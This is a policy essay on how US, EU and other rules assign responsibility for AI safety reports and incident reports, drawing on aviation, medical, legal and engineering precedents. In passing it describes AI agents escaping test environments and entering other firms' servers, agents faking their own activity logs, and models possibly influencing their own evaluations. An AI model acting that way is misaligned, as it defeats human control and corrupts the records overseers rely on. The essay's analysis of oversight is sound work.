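The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would be more lenient toward Larkmoor. It forbids a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its report on a model, or knowingly conveying a false impression. Nobody at Larkmoor knew the figure was wrong, so the company would not have violated the ban, however careless its review. The bill also has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, similar to New York's, but it would excuse little that the ban doesn't already allow. It might protect a company that knowingly rounded a number or simplified an explanation,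 because the ban also covers trivial inaccuracies.

The two laws therefore differ most in how they treat carelessness. New York's law gives Larkmoor a reason to have an engineer check the logs before publication. The federal bill doesn't, and arguably gives it a small reason not to check them, since a reviewer who found the error and let it through would turn an innocent mistake into a violation.

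It is also unclear what a company "knows". In 1987 a US federal appeals court held that a bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. In 2010 another appeals court, in a case about false claims for government money, refused to add up employees' knowledge in that way. Both courts were considering what people knew, so neither decision settles whether Larkmoor knew about the ten second runs if the only record of them was in a log that an AI agent wrote and no employee read.

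The federal bill bans false statements in the public report on a model but not in the quarterly summary of risk from internal use, which it also requires. An employee who invented figures for the summary could still face prosecution, because a separate federal statute makes it a crime to lie to the government knowingly and wilfully. New York's ban covers any statement by a developer about catastrophic risk from its models.

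Neither text expressly requires a developer to correct a mistake it discovers in a published model report. A developer that left a known falsehood on its website would find it hard to argue good faith in a later case, but a clear duty to correct would be simpler. Such a duty would also suit AI-drafted documents, since some of their errors are likely to surface only after publication.

### The auditor signs and the developer does not

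Illinois SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster, the audit report must cover, among other things, whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework, any material departures from it, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Fines for the developer match New York's.

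The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers, and the lead auditor would have to sign to certify the results. The auditor would also have to list everyone who worked on the audit. No one would have to sign the developer's own report on its model.

One line in the bill nearly brings back the designated officer. It requires the auditor to assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for carrying out its framework, much as SB 1047 would have. A developer with no such staff would have to explain why to the auditor, and the public would probably read about it.

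The bill's fines are heavier than New York's, at up to $1 million per violation per day according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill defines a large developer as any company that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a company just above that revenue figure, 17 days of maximum fines for one violation would use up an average year's revenue. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the link to research spending in a statement, arguing that it lets smaller innovators avoid needless red tape. The spending test also covers well-funded laboratories that have hardly started selling anything, which New York's revenue test would miss.

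The maximum penalty would depend heavily on how long a violation "continues." If a false statement is a single act, the maximum is $1 million. If the violation lasts as long as the statement stays on the website, the maximum would be about $90 million after three months.

These audits test only whether a developer kept its own promises, so a developer that promises little can pass.

### What a licensed verifier's partner certifies

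To deal with that problem, the bill adds a second outside check for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, including those for models that only its own staff use.

The June draft that the bill grew out of gave the job of supervising verifiers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

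Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange thing to ask an auditor to judge. An accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules, whereas a verifier would have to weigh a model's value to medical research, for example, against the chance that it helps somebody make a weapon, and two competent and honest verifiers could easily disagree.

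The verifier reports at least every six months, and its lead partner signs each report. By signing, the partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, this one is not limited to what the signer knows, although colleagues, subcontractors and possibly AI agents would have prepared the report. Verifiers applying for a licence must submit their methods and technologies for approval, so the government could at least find out beforehand how much of the work they planned to give to AI.

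The developer then has two weeks to describe how it will fix any weaknesses. The verifier has another week to give an opinion on whether the plan is good enough, and the partner signs this opinion too. By the thirtieth day, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the opinion, with the partner's name, email address and telephone number.

The knowledge standard is different for that summary. A developer that makes a material misrepresentation or omission in it faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the clause mentions neither knowledge nor good faith. If Larkmoor were large enough to need a verifier, and the wrong hacking figure appeared in the summary, Larkmoor could be liable for a mistake that the bill excuses in its public report. A court might read a fault requirement into the word "misrepresentation", but on a plain reading the clause imposes strict responsibility,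 perhaps by accident.

Verifiers, unlike developers, have an express duty to revisit what they have signed. If new information shows that an earlier finding no longer holds, or that the developer's summary has become inaccurate or misleading, the verifier must report it within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

The bill would also improve verifiers' access to evidence. In current practice, Anthropic could remove non-public evidence from METR's assessment. Under the bill, a developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records, systems and staff time on request, subject to reasonable security rules, and the verifier's report would have to describe any significant limit on what it saw. Developers could still redact the public copy, and might be able to remove the partner's name, since personal information is one of the permitted grounds for redaction.

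### Who pays if the verifier is wrong

The bill forbids a verifier to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. The main sanction for a verifier is losing its licence. The Under Secretary's rules must provide for revocation if, among other things, a verifier loses its independence, fails in its duties, or has approved models that turn out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier keeps its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A partner who knowingly lied in a report to the government could also be prosecuted under the general law on false statements.

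Victims would have far less recourse. If a model caused a catastrophe, the verifier that assessed it would be immune from lawsuits over the losses in federal and state courts. The sole exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to prove that the verifier acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk that made harm highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The evidence would have to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The law would treat a verifier that followed the regulations as not having committed wilful misconduct.

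Because the exception covers only death and injury, a business that lost billions in an AI-driven cyberattack could not recover anything from a verifier that had lied about the model. The immunity also protects the organisation but does not mention the partner who signs, which might make the partner easier to sue than the firm. If so, the bill would have created, probably unintentionally, the problem that company liability is meant to avoid.

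Some protection for verifiers makes sense, because one lawsuit over a disaster on this scale would bankrupt any of them, and few firms would enter the business or find an insurer without a limit on their losses. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the licensed-verifier model, welcomed the bill and called for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The licence rules make verifiers accountable to the regulator for outcomes, but do little for anyone harmed. More limited protection, such as a cap on damages, would have kept the business viable without excusing a deliberate lie.

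Verifiers would also depend on the companies they assess for their income. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts and earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, the year before it collapsed. The bill addresses this through conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write. But only a handful of companies would need a verifier, so losing one client would hurt, and rules on shareholdings would not change that. The threat of having its licence revoked, however, would give a verifier reason to record every weakness it finds, because a recorded weakness with an adequate fix is its defence if something goes wrong.

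Individuals do face prison under the bill for one offence. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully breaks such an order, or wilfully directs someone else to break it, could receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An executive who approved a false safety report would face no personal penalty under the bill itself.

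### Where the federal bill stands

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act and will probably not pass the July version. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control the House.

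The rewrite matters to anyone who wants an officer's signature. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Under that rule, a state could hardly require a chief executive to certify a safety report. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the rewrite would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. California could then, in principle, add the certificate it dropped in 2024. Lau and colleagues also mention new disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, which would have auditors examine the part of the work that employees see least.

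OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Critics fairly fault the July text for not protecting insiders. The June draft included employee whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act has none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. This weakens the case for leaving the developer's report unsigned, because enforcing a bill that punishes only knowing falsehoods requires somebody who can tell the government what the company knew.

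### Europe's signed declaration and its Code of Practice

European product law has long separated the signer from the accountable person. Before a manufacturer sells a machine or a toy in the EU, it draws up a declaration of conformity, a short document stating that the product meets the rules. The EU's AI Act will require the same kind of declaration for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, once its duties for them apply.

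A human signs the declaration, which gives their name and function and the company they signed for. It must also state that the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. The Act sets no minimum rank for the signatory, so a quality manager can sign, and the signature mainly serves to identify whom the regulator should ask first. If the system does not comply, the provider faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

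EU law on medical devices gives an employee a larger role without making that person liable for the company's failures. Most manufacturers must have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance", with set qualifications, who makes sure that the technical file and the declaration of conformity are ready and up to date. The manufacturer may not disadvantage this person for doing the job properly. The AI Act has no equivalent, but such a post would suit AI safety documents well because it requires someone competent to read the evidence, and the legal protection makes it easier for that person to refuse.

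General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't need a declaration. Their developers can follow a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to divide responsibility for severe risks among several levels. The board or one of its committees oversees how the company manages these risks, and executives own particular ones. Other staff support and monitor that work, and internal or external assurance providers check whether it is adequate. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, but the Code does not require any executive to vouch for it personally.

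This arrangement is more specific than New York's three contacts because it requires each responsibility to be assigned to someone, but it doesn't go nearly as far as Britain's Senior Managers regime.

The EU's knowledge standard for these developers resembles New York's. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, or that gives the Commission incorrect information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission had asked for Larkmoor's hacking results and received the agent's wrong figure, the dispute would be over whether Larkmoor was negligent. The fines can be much larger than New York's, though. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

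### Who approves reports inside the developers

A law that holds the company answerable leaves it to decide who approves its documents. The three leading developers have given different answers.

For most of 2025, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, based on internal reports about its capabilities and safeguards. They then shared the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. In early 2026, Anthropic replaced that version of the policy with one built around regular risk reports.

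OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group of its staff. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, left approval to corporate governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and named no officer. An official with questions about a particular decision would therefore know which office to call at Anthropic and OpenAI, but would have to start with a committee at Google DeepMind.

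All three policies name who approves a release but not who signs the report behind it, so a chief executive who approves a release has not promised that the report is accurate. The company can also change these rules whenever it likes, although California's law requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

None of the three policies, in those versions, required a report to disclose how much of it AI had written, though some disclosure happens anyway. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It warned that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation. This disclosure is more useful to a reader than a note about who drafted the text, because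 the model helped produce the evidence.

No American law on frontier AI requires a developer to disclose that a model helped to run and interpret its own tests. A large developer in New York must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, and the federal bill has a similar requirement for third parties, but neither covers the model's own role.

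## Whether incident reports should name people

An officer who signs Larkmoor's quarterly summary has had three months to check it, but people who write incident reports get days or hours. Suppose that late on a Friday a Larkmoor AI agent gets out of its test environment and logs in to another company's server. The night-shift engineer cuts the connection, then realises that the agent escaped through a network port that the engineer had left open that afternoon and that nobody else knows about.

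Someone at Larkmoor must write a first report before anyone has established what the agent copied or whether a second agent also got out. Unlike the signer of an attestation, the people who write a first incident report can only set down what they think happened, and some of it will be wrong. Their report is also meant to help officials contain the damage and other developers find out whether they have the same weakness. Both groups need to know about the port, but an engineer who expects to lose their job over it has good reason to leave it out.

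### Aviation's promise to people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

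The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme. NASA still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened on a form with a strip that carries their name and telephone number. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions. They then send the strip back as proof of filing, keep no copy, and remove identifying details before the report enters a public database. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it will record the violation but impose no fine or suspension if the reporter filed within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years. This protection does not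 cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name attached.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has now received about two million in all. The growth is poor evidence that the promise itself led to more reports, because air traffic also grew, NASA began to accept reports online, and airlines started sending it reports in bulk from their internal schemes.

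Denmark changed its approach more suddenly. In 2000 the head of the Danish controllers' union explained on national television that controllers kept quiet about near misses because they feared punishment and the press. Parliament passed a law in 2001 that gave controllers confidentiality and immunity if they reported within 72 hours, unless they had caused an accident or acted with gross negligence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide from an industry safety group called the Global Aviation Information Network, states that Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

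The two numbers people often quote together aren't directly comparable, because the 980 covered many kinds of event. A fairer comparison is reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, which rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. At the same time, the law made reporting compulsory and failure to report an offence, and Naviair wrote to every controller, appointed investigators and told staff what it had learned from their reports. Denmark's experience is therefore good evidence for the whole package but weaker evidence for confidentiality alone. The figures also count only reports, so they don't show whether the skies became safer.

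A named person may fear violence as well as losing a job. In 2004 a man whose wife and children had died in a mid-air collision over southern Germany killed the controller who had been on duty that night. The controller had been working two screens alone while a colleague rested, a practice the company's managers had tolerated for years.

### Fear of blame in hospitals

Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, compared medication errors in eight hospital units in a 1996 study. The better-led units had more recorded errors, though she had expected fewer. Rates across the units ranged from about 2 to about 24 per 1,000 patient-days. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people could talk about mistakes. That ranking closely matched the one by recorded errors. The most likely explanation is that staff in open units hid less,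 but eight units is a very small sample.

Larger surveys show that the fear is common. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality collected staff surveys from 630 hospitals for its 2018 report. On average, only 47% of answers to questions about blame, such as whether mistakes are held against staff, were favourable, and 55% of respondents had reported no safety event in the past year.

Fear may not be the main reason for silence, however. Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in South Australia for a 2006 study, and the barrier most of them named was never hearing what came of their reports. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2012 that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of older patients. For about six in ten of the events, staff had not realised they were supposed to report them. Promising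 the Larkmoor engineer immunity would not solve these problems. Somebody has to decide which events should be reported, train people to recognise them, and tell those who report what happened as a result.

### Nobody answers for silence

For about a decade, engineers and lawyers at General Motors dealt with complaints about an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. US law gives a carmaker five working days to report a safety defect once it has determined that one exists, and General Motors did not make that determination until 2014. The company's compensation fund later linked 124 deaths to the switch. Anton Valukas, the lawyer the company hired to investigate, described a gesture employees called the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at everyone else. He found that the problem had passed through committee after committee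 without anyone taking responsibility for it.

A confidential reporting scheme for engineers might have helped, but plenty of people at General Motors already knew about the switch. The company lacked a person whose job was to report it and who would be in trouble for not doing so.

Anonymous reports can also be incomplete and hard to check. NASA asks for a telephone number because the first account usually leaves something out, and CHIRP, Britain's equivalent scheme, does not normally act on anonymous reports because it can't check them. A confidential report, where somebody trustworthy knows the reporter's name, is therefore much more useful than an anonymous one.

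Under American workplace-safety law, an executive must certify a company's annual injury summary, but the employee who fills in the injury log doesn't have to. Most employers with more than ten staff must keep a log of serious injuries and enter each one within seven days. Every year, from February to April, they must post a summary of the totals where workers can see it. The executive must certify that they have examined the log and reasonably believe, from what they know of how the company recorded the information, that the summary is correct and complete. The executive can be an owner, a corporate officer, the most senior official at the site or that person's boss. The summary doesn't name injured workers.

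The executive is therefore vouching mainly for a process, which someone far from the shop floor can honestly do. It is hard to tell whether the certificate has improved the numbers, because it was introduced in 2002 together with new definitions of which injuries count, so the totals before and after are not comparable. The certificate clearly didn't remove workers' fear of reporting injuries. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported a survey of doctors and nurses who treat workplace injuries. Two-thirds had seen workers afraid of discipline for reporting an injury. More than a third had been pressured to give too little treatment, which can keep an injury out of the log.

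California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour by its models, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

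### What the AI laws ask for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, pointed to aviation and medicine as models for reporting AI incidents. The laws that followed adopted a central office to collect reports, but not the protections those fields promise to individuals who report.

California's incident section, available on Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's list is identical. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House, has a similar list but would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security add requirements by regulation.

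| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
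| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death or injury | Counts if it causes death or injury | Counts in every case |
| Corrections | Developer may amend | Developer may amend | Developer may amend |
| Public access | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Confidential submission; access for staff who need to know |
| Named signer | None | None | None, unless a regulation adds one |

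Each system also accepts reports from the public, which would include an employee writing in a private capacity. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing public reports is optional.

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to the office's portal and lists the two kinds of report the portal accepts. It states that developers and the public can submit confidentially, but does not mention a signature, a job title or a declaration that the contents are true. The portal's form may ask for contact details, but the statute doesn't require them.

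"Confidential" has a narrower meaning here than it does at NASA. The exemption mostly protects the company by keeping reports from journalists and competitors, but the reports can still reach the people who enforce the law. California's attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. None of the three texts would stop a prosecutor from using the engineer's account of the port against the engineer.

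The first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry on a list of reports due to the legislature. The law requires the report to combine incidents and leave out names, and there may be very few incidents to combine, so the first public information from the system will probably be sparse.

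### Seventy-two hours and an AI draft

Each deadline runs from when somebody at the company knows something, which can be hard to determine. California's deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" an incident, a word that the law does not define, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face caught and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI's logs held some evidence from the start, but a company can store evidence for a long time before anyone understands it. New York's wording is better, because a developer that has learned the relevant facts can't put off the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred. General Motors would have found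 New York's rule harder to get around than the rule for carmakers.

Once the reporting period starts, the volume of evidence gives people a reason to use AI. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents over roughly five days. At half a minute each, one person would need about 147 hours to read them, twice the time New York allows for the whole report. Larkmoor's staff would almost certainly give the logs to an AI model and ask what happened, and by Sunday night they would have a fluent four-page account that included a cause.

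Those pages would be most useful as a guide to which log entries to read. As a report to a regulator, they have two weaknesses. A model asked for a cause will usually supply one, whether or not the evidence supports it yet. The logs may also be unreliable. Mission Local reports that METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An accurate AI summary of a falsified log may still be wrong about what happened, and a tired reviewer at hour seventy is unlikely to catch the error.

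The statutes require less than people drafting reports may assume, since none of the four required items is a cause. The Larkmoor engineer could dictate all four in twenty minutes: the date, that an agent evaded the company's control, that it entered another firm's server and has since lost its connection, and that this happened during internal testing. Larkmoor could then send its analysis of the cause as an amendment, once somebody has checked it.

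The right to amend makes this approach safe and reduces the temptation to delay reporting until the full story is clear. But none of the three texts requires amendment, so an AI model's early guess could stay on file permanently, as an uncorrected error could in a published model report. Europe's Code of Practice deals with this by requiring a series of reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Code sets reporting deadlines by severity. The deadline for the first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The final report is the better place for an AI-assisted analysis of causes, with a provenance record attached.

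### Protecting the reporter and naming the officer

A rule can protect frontline staff and still hold senior officers accountable, because the two aims concern different people and different statements. Under a two-level rule, the Larkmoor engineer would report to an intake office that keeps the engineer's name confidential, and would have immunity for honest mistakes. A senior officer would separately be accountable for whether everything reportable had reached the regulator.

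The officer should probably not sign the 72-hour report, which needs only a point of contact. Few executives would sign four pages of guesses without consulting a lawyer, and that would use up the 72 hours. The officer's statement belongs in a regular filing such as the quarterly summary. Following the workplace-injury model, the officer could state how many internal reports the company received, how many it sent to the state and why it withheld the rest, and confirm that they have examined the list and know how staff compiled it. An outside auditor could compare that list with the intake office's records. A gap like the alleged one between 27 and more than 80 would then need a written explanation from a named person.

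This would not have brought the Hugging Face attack to California's attention, since SB 53 did not cover it. An OpenAI officer could have truthfully certified that a list with no incidents was complete. The case for naming an officer therefore depends on first widening the definition of an incident. The FRONTIER Act would do so by counting any loss of control. Recommendations that the Governor of California announced on 18 November 2026 would also expand incident reporting. Ziosi and others also argue in the Carnegie report that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

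Widening the definition would also make AI reporting more like the aviation reporting we have evidence on. NASA and Denmark protect people who report near misses, but both withdraw that protection after an accident. California's and New York's lists consist mostly of events that have already hurt someone, for which aviation doesn't promise immunity. An escape that harmed nobody is like two aircraft passing too close, and some evidence supports promising protection to the engineer who reports that kind of event. After a death, investigators will want names and courts can compel developers to provide them, so a developer that promised never to name its staff couldn't keep that promise.

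A more awkward problem is that officers have a reason to discourage reports if each one makes them look bad, and the American injury figures suggest that managers act on such incentives. A rule can reduce this problem by penalising officers for omitting incidents, but never for the number reported. It can also keep the intake office out of the officer's control, just as pilots report to NASA, which is independent of the aviation regulator. A regulator might even treat a very short list of incidents from a company with thousands of agents as a reason to inspect it.

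Anonymity works worst in a small team. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among the thousands who report each month. Perhaps four people at Larkmoor can open a port on that network, and only one of them was working on Friday, so every colleague who reads about the port will know who opened it even if the report omits the name. Omitting the port as well would protect the engineer but make the report useless to other developers. Companies are also hard to anonymize. Only a handful are large enough to have such incidents, so everyone in the industry may recognize the companies in a state summary of two anonymous events.

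Where colleagues can guess the name, the engineer needs protection from what the company might do with it. Mondaq explains that once an employee covered by California's whistleblower protections shows a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the covered group, which consists of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who keeps the servers running at night might not. That engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but not people who report a port they left open when no law has been broken.

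## How rules assign responsibility for text that AI largely wrote

AI agents draft most of Larkmoor's longer documents. The state AI laws hold the company responsible for those documents but don't specify how the AI's share of the drafting should affect what people sign, check or keep. Rules in other fields fall into roughly four types. The oldest treats the signer as having adopted every word, whoever drafted it. A newer California law on police reports requires a notice, a signature and saved drafts. European law excuses publishers from labelling AI text if somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, and American drug law requires a designated unit to approve or reject documents.

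### Court filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in a US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence. If some evidence is still missing, the lawyer can flag the claim as one that further investigation will probably support. The rule does not mention AI and applies in the same way whether the signer, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the text.

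Judges have held lawyers strictly to their duty to check AI-drafted filings they sign. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case described in Mondaq's *Signature Sanctions*, a lawyer used AI to draft a motion that cited nonexistent cases. Two other lawyers had signed the motion without helping to prepare it. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each, holding that a signer cannot delegate the duty to check.

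The signer in *Leiske v. Kidd* had more of an excuse. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), a senior partner used an AI tool to draft parts of a brief for Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has its own version of Rule 11, and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The brief contained invented quotations, and the corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In November 2026 the court fined the partner $2,500, payable personally.

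A law firm normally shares responsibility for its partners' violations, but the court spared this one because it had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and trained more than 200 employees. The partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had been testing a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. The result is reasonable on those facts, but in other cases it could let a company with an impressive written policy leave its employees responsible for mistakes that its own deadlines made likely.

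Penalties vary widely. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal judge in Brooklyn found that citing one invented case violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction, because a penalty should go no further than deterrence requires. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a harsher outcome in a trademark case called *Flycatcher*. The defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, and more false citations followed after the court demanded an explanation. The lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review without personally checking the citations. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against the client, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

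The judge in *Flycatcher* raised the issue without a formal request from the other side, and in that court a judge who does so must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. The conduct met that test because the lawyer either knew the citations were bad or avoided finding out. When an opponent asks for sanctions, carelessness can be enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A similar grace period would suit safety filings, where early correction matters more than punishment.

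Some courts adopted rules specifically for AI. Florida's Fifteenth Judicial Circuit required lawyers to name any generative AI program they had used, certify that they had verified every fact and citation, and accept "full responsibility for the contents of this filing". The *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* (2026) of Florida's Seventh Judicial Circuit allowed judges to impose sanctions when a filing prepared with AI lacked the required certificate, even if the filing contained no errors.

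In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida replaced this patchwork. Everyone who signs a court document in the state now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. Sanctions can include a reprimand, dismissal of the case and payment of attorney fees, according to the ABA Journal. The next day a federal magistrate judge proposed a similar clause for the national rule, partly to stop individual judges from issuing more of their own orders about AI (Barksdale, 2026, *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21*).

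### Engineers' seals and scientific authorship

An engineer's seal on a drawing commits the engineer to more than a lawyer's signature does. US licensing rules generally allow engineers to seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The national council that writes model rules for the state licensing boards defines this as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". An engineer who first sees a drawing when it is finished may therefore be forbidden to seal it, even after checking it and finding nothing wrong. Some states make exceptions for standard designs and other special cases.

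Licensing boards can suspend or revoke an engineer's licence. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineering firm had approved a steel fabricator's drawings without anyone calculating whether a revised connection could hold the load. Missouri revoked the licences of Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, and Jack Gillum, who had left the details to Duncan but whose seal was on the structural drawings. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

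The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers applied these ideas to AI in an advisory opinion, Case 24-02. An engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant, then checked the key facts against professional journals and reviewed the text thoroughly. The engineer also used AI-assisted tools to produce design documents but gave them only a high-level review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the designs.

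The board accepted the use of AI to write the report but criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into the software. It found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the design documents. It saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it, because engineers don't normally disclose which software they use.

The board's comparison with ordinary software works less well for agents. A drafting program draws the beam that the engineer specified, but an agent may decide which loads to test. At level 3 of Epoch AI's scale, AI does large chunks of the work under an engineer's close direction, and the engineer could plausibly claim direct control. That claim is much weaker at level 4, where a person supervises and approves work that AI completed from a high-level request.

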